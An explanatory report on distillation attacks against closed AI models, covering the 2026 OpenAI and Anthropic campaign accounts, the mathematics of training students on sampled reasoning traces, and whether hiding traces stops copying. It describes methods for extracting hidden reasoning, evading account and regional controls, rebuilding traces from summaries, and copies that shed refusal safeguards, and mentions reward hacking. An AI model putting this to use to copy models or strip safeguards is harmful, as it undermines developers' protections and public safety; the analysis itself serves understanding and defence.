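# Distillation Attacks on Closed AI Models: Copying Abilities Through Sampled Reasoning, and What Happens to the Safeguards

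## What is a distillation attack on a closed model?

A distillation attack is the large-scale use of one developer's AI model to produce training data for another model without the first developer's permission. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, noticed a wave of requests designed to make its models write out reasoning it hides from customers. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 such requests from about 4,000 users. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but gave no technical evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot had denied earlier that summer that distillation produced its Kimi K3 model.

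### The parts

OpenAI's main models are closed, meaning the company keeps their weights private and outsiders can only send requests and read the replies. Weights (or parameters) are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and retrain it. Many of the leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights.

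Business customers usually reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Because the requests are automated, one customer can send thousands in an hour. A request and its response together are called an exchange, and companies mostly measure the size of a distillation campaign by its number of exchanges.

In distillation, the teacher is the model that produces the training data, and the student is the model that learns from it. The student has usually already been pretrained on a very large amount of text. The teacher's outputs are used afterwards, when developers train the student to follow instructions and solve problems rather than just continue a text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student learns to reproduce example outputs, here the teacher's. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student produces its own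 attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well, so the teacher supplies the tasks or the scores. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes people using Claude for both, by collecting its responses for direct training, generating tens of thousands of tasks for RL, and having it grade answers against a rubric.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The programmer Armin Ronacher complains that the industry has made it sound exotic when it is ordinary text. He explains that the model writes its reasoning first, special markers separate it from the answer, and the provider's software sends the two to different places. Providers of closed models typically withhold the trace, which makes it hidden reasoning ("protected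 reasoning" in OpenAI's vocabulary), and show a shortened version called the reasoning summary. OpenAI's developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason for withholding it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models at the institute Ai2, suspects a commercial reason as well. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he suggests that Google first showed users the reasoning of its Gemini models but soon began to hide it because it feared distillation.

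### With permission and without

Distillation is everyday practice in the industry. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, an example that comes from Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. (Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.)

In *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, tried to distinguish authorised from adversarial distillation. It defines authorised distillation as distillation within a company, or of an open model whose licence permits it. The Forum says adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access by people who see only the teacher's outputs, and often breaks the developer's terms of use or licence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated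 model-distillation campaign*, its account of the July case, gives a shorter definition: the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another.

Permission is the only feature on the Forum's list that really separates the two kinds of distillation. A company shrinking its own model can train the student on the model's internal activations, which an outsider cannot do. But the Forum's authorised methods also include training on inputs and outputs alone, which is technically what the outsider does. The Forum also refers to "malicious actors" throughout, which assumes a motive that a commercial rival may not have, since it may simply want a better coding model.

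Its definition also leaves a large grey area. A university group that trains a small research model on a closed model's answers is outside the company and has no open licence, yet Toner describes this as a largely accepted practice so long as the result does not compete commercially with the teacher. Terms of service generally forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs, but according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, also by Lambert, companies have mostly not enforced the clause. He includes his own work in the grey area, since the Olmo models he and his colleagues built learned from a mix of open and closed teachers. Elon Musk's company xAI belongs there too. Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

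Lambert describes a harder case, in which a developer uses a GPT model to make training data for a small tool that converts PDF files into clean text, runs the tool over a huge number of documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. He leaves open whether the new model is a distillation of GPT, and the Forum's definition does not settle it either.

Whether copying clearly counts as an attack usually depends on the conduct around it. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In its February report, it attributes 16 million exchanges to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The exchanges came through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent, and it cites both its terms of service and its regional restrictions. A single request in such a campaign can look harmless. The typical one that Anthropic prints asks for careful data analysis with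 complete reasoning, which any paying customer might request.

### Copying answers is not stealing weights

The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes. Toner explains that someone who got that file out of the company would have the model with all its abilities and could modify it freely, without needing the research team, the months of work, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

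A distiller gets a large amount of text, but no part of that file. To use the text, they need a student model, the computing power to train it and people who know how. The student remains a different network with its own weights, and how far it improves depends partly on how many outputs the distiller collected. Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot take an entire model. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes the same point with an older term from computer security, saying the model is still a black box that the distiller can query but not open.

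For much simpler models the gap between querying and stealing can close entirely. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied the prediction services that Amazon and others were then selling. Many of these returned a precise confidence value with each answer. In a logistic regression, a simple classifier, that value for an input $\mathbf{x}$ is

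$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}}$$

where the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $\beta$ are the secret. Rearranged, this gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta$$

which is a linear equation in the unknowns. With $d$ input features there are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries will very probably yield enough equations to solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service in this way with 650 queries and 70 seconds. (They had trained the victim models themselves, in their own accounts.) Withholding the confidence values made extraction slower, by up to a factor of 100 in queries for some types of model, but did not prevent it.

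A large language model has billions of weights and mostly returns text, so an outsider can't get a simple system of equations like that from it. Distillers of language models have the more modest goal of training a student that behaves like the teacher on the tasks they care about, whatever its weights.

### Where the safeguards sit

A closed model offered to the public has several layers of protection. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, which stores that behavior in the same weights as its skills. The other layers are part of the service around the model, either as separate software that the provider runs or as work done by its staff.

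| Safeguard | What it does | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Makes the model itself decline harmful requests, and in some newer models requests for its hidden reasoning | Weights |
| Input and output classifiers | Check requests and replies, and can block them | Service |
| API restrictions | Withhold the reasoning trace and limit its reuse between conversations, models and organisations | Service |
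| Account controls | Verify customers, exclude regions, keep some abilities for vetted partners | Service |
| Monitoring and investigation | Look for patterns across many accounts and ban offenders | Service |

The details vary by company. In December 2025, ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* described most of these layers as part of OpenAI's plans to stop hackers. By November 2026, OpenAI was using the same kinds of defence against distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists model training, classifiers, API-level protections and investigations, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, details the API restrictions in the table.

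The two locations matter because the safeguards in each fare differently when abilities move to another model. Someone who stole the weights would also get the refusal training, which they could then try to train away, but they would not get the classifiers, account checks or investigators. Distillation moves no weights, so no safeguards carry over by default. The teacher's refusals can reach the student only as text, if some of them end up in the training data. The teacher's classifiers can't be passed on even that way, and at most leave gaps in the data where they blocked answers. The student's developer may build its own safeguards.

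OpenAI gives the example of an adversary who distils a model's hacking skills and uses the copy for attacks that the original would have refused to assist (a safeguard in the weights) or that its other safeguards would have blocked (in the service). Experiments are needed to establish how much refusal behaviour survives the copying, and published statements about it differ in strength. Anthropic calls it "unlikely" that illicit copies keep the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum claims in its introduction only that copying the abilities does not necessarily copy the safety measures. Sokhansanj thinks that nobody yet knows enough, and wants a US government institute to test whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them.

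### From compression to accusation

The term "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) at Google, who used it for a way to cut the cost of running one's own models. The models that learn best are often too large and slow to serve to millions of users, so *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* proposed training a large model first and then teaching a small one to imitate it. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors, while a smaller one trained in the ordinary way, without the large network's regularisation, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's outputs, it made 74.

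The idea is older than the name, and Hinton and colleagues credit Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) traces it through the literature under labels such as "model compression" (2006) and "mimicking models" (2014).

In that original form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Lambert points out that customers of a closed model cannot do this because the API does not give them the necessary information. He would rather use the term "synthetic data" for what people now call distillation, which is collecting a stronger model's outputs and training your own model to predict them. Toner and Sokhansanj both describe the same broadening of the word, and Sokhansanj's broad sense also includes using a strong model as a judge in RL. The term once meant compressing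 a model one owned, but it now also covers learning from a competitor's model.

OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the word "inappropriately", according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence". Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek draw large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, as Just Security reported in June 2026.

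### Two disputed words

The accused are not the only ones who object to the words "attack" and "theft". Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a horrible term. He worries that it will give a bad name to a technique that academics and small companies depend on, when the problem is how some laboratories get access. He proposes "jailbreaking or abuse" instead. "Jailbreaking" seems too narrow, since it means tricking a model past its restrictions, and many of the exchanges that Anthropic counted were apparently ordinary coding and analysis tasks sent through false accounts. "Abuse" fits those exchanges better. Toner keeps the established phrase but writes "so-called" in front of it.

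China's Ministry of Commerce goes further than either. In September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accused Chinese companies of malicious distillation on an industrial scale, while acknowledging that the technique itself is legitimate. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry replied that the charge had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The ministry also said that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions only one American case, Inkling, a model from the US company Thinking Machines that reportedly drew some early training data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so if its licence allows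 such use, this would count as authorised distillation under the Forum's definition.

Google calls distillation attacks intellectual property theft. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* treats that complaint with open irony and responds that the companies now complaining trained their own models on scraped articles and pirated books. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that the copying is harmless.

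Sokhansanj objects to "theft" on more specific grounds. Distillers do not break in or take weights or source code, and any account holder could get the kind of answers they collect. He wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence this was happening. That premise has since weakened. In a paper dated 10 August, independent researchers reported recovering hidden reasoning in plain text from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the providers closed the gaps after the researchers warned them. Anthropic claimed in September that Moonshot had done the same to Claude. Tom's Hardware notes that the July requests to OpenAI were attempts and "not necessarily successful".

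## How does training on another model's reasoning traces copy its abilities?

A student model copies a teacher by learning to predict the teacher's text, one small piece at a time. Once a developer has the reasoning traces, this training needs no further contact with the teacher, and the process is the same with or without permission. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed public descriptions. It covers an authorised case, in which DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into six smaller models from the open-weight Qwen and Llama families.

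### From questions to a trained student

Distillation starts with a list of questions, and the choice of questions strongly affects how well the trained model performs. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest training set that would turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them maths problems from a single collection. They then discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could answer, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions for which the teacher had written long reasoning traces. When they picked 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, scores on a hard maths test were around 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the 1,000.

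The developer sends each question to the teacher and stores the reasoning trace with the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues used a Gemini model whose API returned the trace at the time. DeepSeek sampled several responses per question, which takes more compute but lets the developer throw away the failures.

The developer finds the failures by comparing each final answer with a known one. Software can do this for a maths problem with a definite result, and it can test a program by running it. Where neither check worked, DeepSeek had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge the response against a reference answer. DeepSeek also dropped traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. Some 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, brought the set to 804,745. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of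 one), or about 4.3 billion tokens of training text in total.

It is less clear how much the filtering matters. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the teacher's mistakes because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. The student still improved a great deal after fine-tuning on this set, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

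The developer can then continue with RL, which no longer uses the teacher's text. In DeepSeek's version, the model makes 16 attempts at a question, a program gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, and training compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. DeepSeek used this method to make R1 but skipped the RL stage for the six small models, although Guo and colleagues expected that RL could raise those models' scores substantially.

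### The teacher as grader and task writer

A strong model can also supply the tasks and the scores for RL, and DeepSeek again used its own models for this. It had collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites but lacked the test cases that the sites use for marking. So it had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate them, then used known correct and incorrect submissions to filter out bad test cases. DeepSeek-V3 also compared pairs of responses to general requests, and DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 of these pairs to score responses during RL.

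The Frontier Model Forum lists adversarial versions of the same idea. A distiller may ask the teacher to criticise and improve a draft reasoning trace, or to explain in full how it grades an answer. The student can then train on that explanation as a piece of reasoning. In another method, a third model (the discriminator) learns to distinguish the teacher's responses from the student's, and the student trains until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

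A grader's verdict can be a single word, so the student may never see the teacher's solutions. But this kind of reward is less reliable. Guo and colleagues found that a model in training can learn to exploit the weaknesses of the model that scores it, which is known as reward hacking. They used this kind of reward for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of RL.

### What fine-tuning changes

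During fine-tuning, the student reads a question and the teacher's response up to some point, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that the teacher actually produced. Adding these losses up over each trace and averaging over all the traces in the set $D$ gives

$$L=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{t}-\log p_{\text{student}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

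where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, including the question. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower $L$.

An outsider can use this formula because it doesn't require the teacher's probabilities. The original method of Hinton and colleagues needs those probabilities. It divides both models' raw scores by a "temperature" above 1 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the small probabilities count for more.

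A small example shows why the text is enough. Suppose that only three tokens, A, B and C, could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The student's expected loss, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.4)\approx 1.175$$

The lowest possible loss is the one the student would have if it matched the teacher exactly:

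$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.802$$

Training can remove the 0.373 gap, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The other 0.802 comes from randomness in the teacher's own choices, and no student can get below it.

The distiller sees only one sampled token each time, never the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training on that token pushes its raw score in the student up by 1 minus the probability the student gave it, and pushes every other token's raw score down by the probability the student gave that other token.

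| Token sampled | How often | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| B | 20% | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| C | 10% | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Average | | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The average push on each token is the teacher's probability minus the student's, so it moves the student towards the teacher and reaches zero only when the two agree. At a temperature of 1, the method of Hinton and colleagues gives exactly this average push in one step, without sampling. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prove the same for whole traces, where the sampled loss changes the student's weights, on average, in the same direction and by the same amount as the loss that uses the full probabilities.

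The proof assumes that the traces are unaltered samples from the teacher at a temperature of 1. If a developer keeps only the traces with correct answers, the student instead moves towards the teacher's behaviour in its successful attempts, which is usually what the developer wants.

Learning from sampled text is less efficient than learning from the teacher's full probabilities. One sample of A is weak evidence of whether the teacher's probability for it was 0.7 or 0.4, and a run of unlucky samples can push the student the wrong way. Hinton and colleagues point out that full probabilities carry much more information per example, so a student can often learn from much less data. An outsider who has only samples can make up for this by collecting more text. The same opening text rarely appears twice in a set of long traces, so the student has to average across many similar passages.

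### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

A falling loss shows only that the student has become better at predicting text like the samples. In 2023, many people in the industry thought that models cheaply trained to imitate ChatGPT had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses, most of which they found online.

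Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, while the imitation model used one 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time. Almost all the imitation model's answers had an authoritative tone. Its answer to one machine learning question followed ChatGPT's layout of overview, list and summary, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss errors like these.

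Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better than imitating it broadly. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20. Training on the general conversations lowered its score to 15, while training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised it to 27. ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model already learned in pretraining, so open developers should build better base models rather than rely on imitation. They also listed methods they had not tried, including RL with the teacher's help and cleverer ways of choosing the data.

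### What changed in 2025

DeepSeek's distilled models and s1 both appeared in January 2025, and their scores were hard to explain as copied style alone. The table gives percentage scores on three tests with checkable answers. AIME 2024 is a US school maths competition with 30 problems, MATH-500 has 500 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Training samples from the teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
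|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | none | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 800,000 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32 billion | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before s1 training | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, the same model after training | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |

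Training on only 1,000 traces raised s1's AIME score from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15. Its teacher, the Gemini model, got 18. Muennighoff and colleagues then raised s1's score to 17 by using software to append the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. They presented the steady rise of accuracy with longer reasoning as a main result. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that such a rise comes mostly, and perhaps entirely, from cutting the reasoning short at the low end, and that it appears in models with or without distillation. The earlier gain from 8 to 15 is better evidence that reasoning ability transferred, because it came before s1's reasoning was extended.

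The content of the training text probably matters more than the amount. A thousand traces are far less text than the 150 million tokens that Gudibande and colleagues used, so the amount does not explain the difference from 2023. A ChatGPT conversation from 2023 mostly shows conclusions, whereas a reasoning trace also includes the false starts and checks that led to them. Guo and colleagues note that even answers written by people often leave out reflection and verification. A student that has learned to write out its working only has to get the next small step right, instead of the whole calculation at once.

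The students were also stronger. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve 84% of MATH-500 before training on the traces, so it already had much of the ability that the traces brought out. This fits what Gudibande and colleagues had said about base models. The 2025 projects also focused mostly on maths and code, which is closer to the narrow imitation that had worked in 2023 than to copying everything ChatGPT could do.

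The older finding about knowledge seems to have held up better. Guo and colleagues' model with 1.5 billion parameters leads GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on the maths tests and on Codeforces, a measure of competition programming. They call it remarkable that such a small model beats the best closed models, but they compare it only with these two, neither of which is a reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, which also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, the small model is 16 points behind GPT-4o. Longer reasoning doesn't readily fill such gaps. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on 1,000 factual questions and found that longer reasoning consistently improved accuracy only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model and GPT-5 mini also gave more false answers when they reasoned for longer. So a student that learns to reason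 at length probably doesn't gain many new facts.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning, or both

A developer could also train a model with RL instead of distilling it from a teacher. Guo and colleagues tried this on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1. They concluded that small models gain more from distillation from a strong teacher than from direct RL training.

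Javaheri and colleagues (September 2026) found the opposite ranking. They were testing defences such as reasoning summaries and deliberately spoiled traces, so they needed to know how a capable distiller would train. They compared distillation with RL on eight base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using the same maths questions for both. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with RL, except that the smallest student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Each student trained for one pass on one trace per question. The scores below are average accuracies on GSM8K (school-level word problems), Minerva Math and MATH500 (both competition maths).

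| Base model | Untrained | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | not run |
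| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | not run |

RL beat distillation in seven of the eight models, and combining the two did best in all five models where it was tried. For the Qwen models, distilling before RL added only 0.5 to 1.3 points over RL alone, and the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. For Gemma and Llama, it added 6 to 7 points, which is much stronger evidence that the teacher's traces helped.

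The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often answers by writing Python code and then making up the output. Because this sometimes gives the right answer, RL reinforces it. The teacher's traces contained no code, so distillation removed the behavior.

To find out why the combination works, Javaheri and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

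$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and a question that the model gets right only 2% of the time has a pass@128 of about 92%. They drew 256 answers per question and calculated the results for $k$ up to 128. RL gave the better pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy. At high $k$, distillation came out ahead, which means that the distilled models could solve more of the problems at least occasionally.

Occasional success is what RL needs. In the formula for $A_i$, if all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the average and training has nothing to reinforce. With a success rate of 0.1%, only about 1.6% of such groups contain a correct attempt. If distillation raises the rate to 2%, about 28% of them do, and RL can turn rare successes into reliable ones. (These rates are only an illustration.)

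Javaheri and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in which errors each method penalizes. The distillation loss becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes, so the student spreads its probability over everything the teacher tends to write. This is called mode-covering, and it also puts some probability on wrong answers that lie between the teacher's usual outputs. RL is mode-seeking because it rewards the student for any correct answer, even if the student stops producing other correct answers.

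In the three-token example, the KL divergence in the distillation loss is infinite for a student that always picks A, because the teacher picks B or C 30% of the time and this student never does. The reverse divergence, which weights each token by the student's own probabilities, is 0.357, lower than the original student's 0.422. Javaheri and colleagues prove that a common form of RL amounts to minimising the reverse divergence between the student and an ideal teacher that favours all correct answers equally. They use this proof to explain the pass@k results, but call that explanation speculative.

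The conflict with DeepSeek's result depends partly on how good the RL is. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Javaheri and colleagues compared versions that others had already trained. The best RL version averaged 93.6%, the one distilled from R1 91.4%, and a weaker RL version 85.1%. The testing may also have favoured RL. They cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens, but the maths samples in DeepSeek's training set average about 6,100, so a student that had learned to reason at that length might be cut off before it finished. The limit could also explain why the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 80.1% to 54.4% when they replaced its usual teacher with Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model.

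Filtering the traces for correctness did not change the ranking. It raised the scores of the Qwen students with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters by less than a percentage point, but lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter student's score from 61.1% to 42.9%. The paper does not explain the drop.

Javaheri and colleagues stopped the combined runs at 3 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for RL on larger models, and they tested only maths. A company building a competitor to Claude or GPT would presumably use a far larger student and care at least as much about coding. R1 shows that alternating fine-tuning and RL also works in a model with 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek used reasoning traces from its own models, so R1 doesn't show how much a rival's traces would add at that size.

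## What does the hidden reasoning add, and does hiding it stop the copying?

A distiller who queries a closed model normally gets a final answer and a summary of the reasoning, but not the full trace. Hiding the trace withholds some of the best training material, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the answer and summary already show much of the reasoning and a distiller can try to reconstruct the rest.

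### What a trace contains that an answer doesn't

The simplest way to measure what reasoning traces add is to train the same student with and without them, using a teacher that doesn't hide them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov did this in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), with DeepSeek's open-weight R1 as the teacher and 10,000 questions. Their student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and maths problems, before this training. Training on R1's traces and answers raised the score to 43.7%, while training on the answers alone lowered it to 21.6%.

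A toy calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose that a problem takes five steps and the student has four plausible options at each one, which makes $4^5=1{,}024$ possible routes. A correct answer tells the student only that some route works, while a trace shows which one. RL can search for the route by trial, but if the student guesses at random, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a success is

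$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{16}\approx 1.6\%$$

Now suppose that the distiller also has a summary that settles three of the five steps. Only 16 routes remain, and the chance becomes

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{16}\right)^{16}\approx 64\%$$

Real problems are messier, but the calculation shows why a partial account of the reasoning might be a poor substitute for the trace right after SFT and a decent one after RL.

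The security firm Xint believes raw reasoning makes much richer training data than final answers because it includes corrections and abandoned attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. That is plausible, since a student that never sees a mistake corrected has little chance to learn how to correct one. But Zhang and colleagues found that artificial traces that went straight to the answer took the Qwen student to 74.1% on the maths test MATH500, while R1's real traces took it to 72.2%. They suggest that R1's dead ends were noise to the student. The gap is only about ten problems out of 500, so it could be chance, and on JEEBench the real traces were well ahead (43.7% to 33.2%). It isn't clear yet how much the false starts help the student.

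Providers also have reasons unrelated to rivals for hiding traces. Zhang and colleagues note that a trace can expose confidential instructions, safety policies or private information. But customers want to see what the model is doing. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a post on his personal blog, argues that the trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Summaries are a compromise between hiding the trace and showing it in full.

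Summaries vary a lot in how much of the reasoning they reveal. Javaheri and colleagues print a two-sentence summary from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that includes the entire calculation for a question about the number of orders in which someone can eat seven pieces of fruit. Zhang and colleagues print a vaguer summary from GPT-5.4 mini for a problem about vectors. It includes the plan to "set the proportional relationship" but none of the algebra, all of which appears in the final answer below it. Hiding the full reasoning on problems like these conceals little.

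### OpenAI's study of hacking skills

In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of an internal study on whether a student that learns from harmless coding and defensive security work also gets better at hacking, and how much the exact traces add.

OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained student. The baseline student learned from what users normally see: final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions (the commands a model sends to other software and the results it gets back). The comparison student had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI tested both on cybersecurity benchmarks after SFT and after RL.

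According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student with the exact traces usually did better than the baseline student after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After the additional training, it did better only at the largest inference budget OpenAI tested (the amount of computation a model may use while it works on a task). At smaller budgets, the baseline student did better.

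Other accounts make the traces look more valuable. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, a report from the news agency ANI, says that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets" after RL. This is compatible with OKdiario's version but leaves out that the baseline student did better at the lower budgets. O'Shei writes that students with exact traces did better after SFT and "lightweight" RL but doesn't mention budgets, so someone who read only his post would think that those students did better at every budget.

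One likely reason the result depends on the budget is that a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length and does badly if it has to stop early. Another is that distillation may help more with problems the student solves only occasionally, as the pass@k results suggested. If a large inference budget lets a model try more approaches, the exact traces may have helped at that budget without improving the student's ordinary performance.

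The largest budget probably also matters most for security, because a criminal or a state that wants to break into a valuable system can pay to run a model for a long time. Still, a lead at a single budget is weak evidence. It could be the start of a trend that continues with more computing power, or it could be chance, and the press accounts don't give the size of the lead. According to OKdiario, OpenAI drew the fairly modest conclusion that the results suggest protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it did report results that partly count against it.

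A more basic problem with the comparison is that OpenAI describes its baseline as the visible content itself, but a distiller could first turn that content into something that looks like a reasoning trace and then train on the result.

### Rebuilding the trace from visible text

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this. They used the traces of an open-weight model to train a separate model to write out detailed working when given the question, the final answer and usually the summary. The student then trained on this artificial working in place of the hidden trace. The working only has to get from the question to the answer by sensible steps, whether or not it matches what the closed model wrote. This is much easier for a model that already knows the answer.

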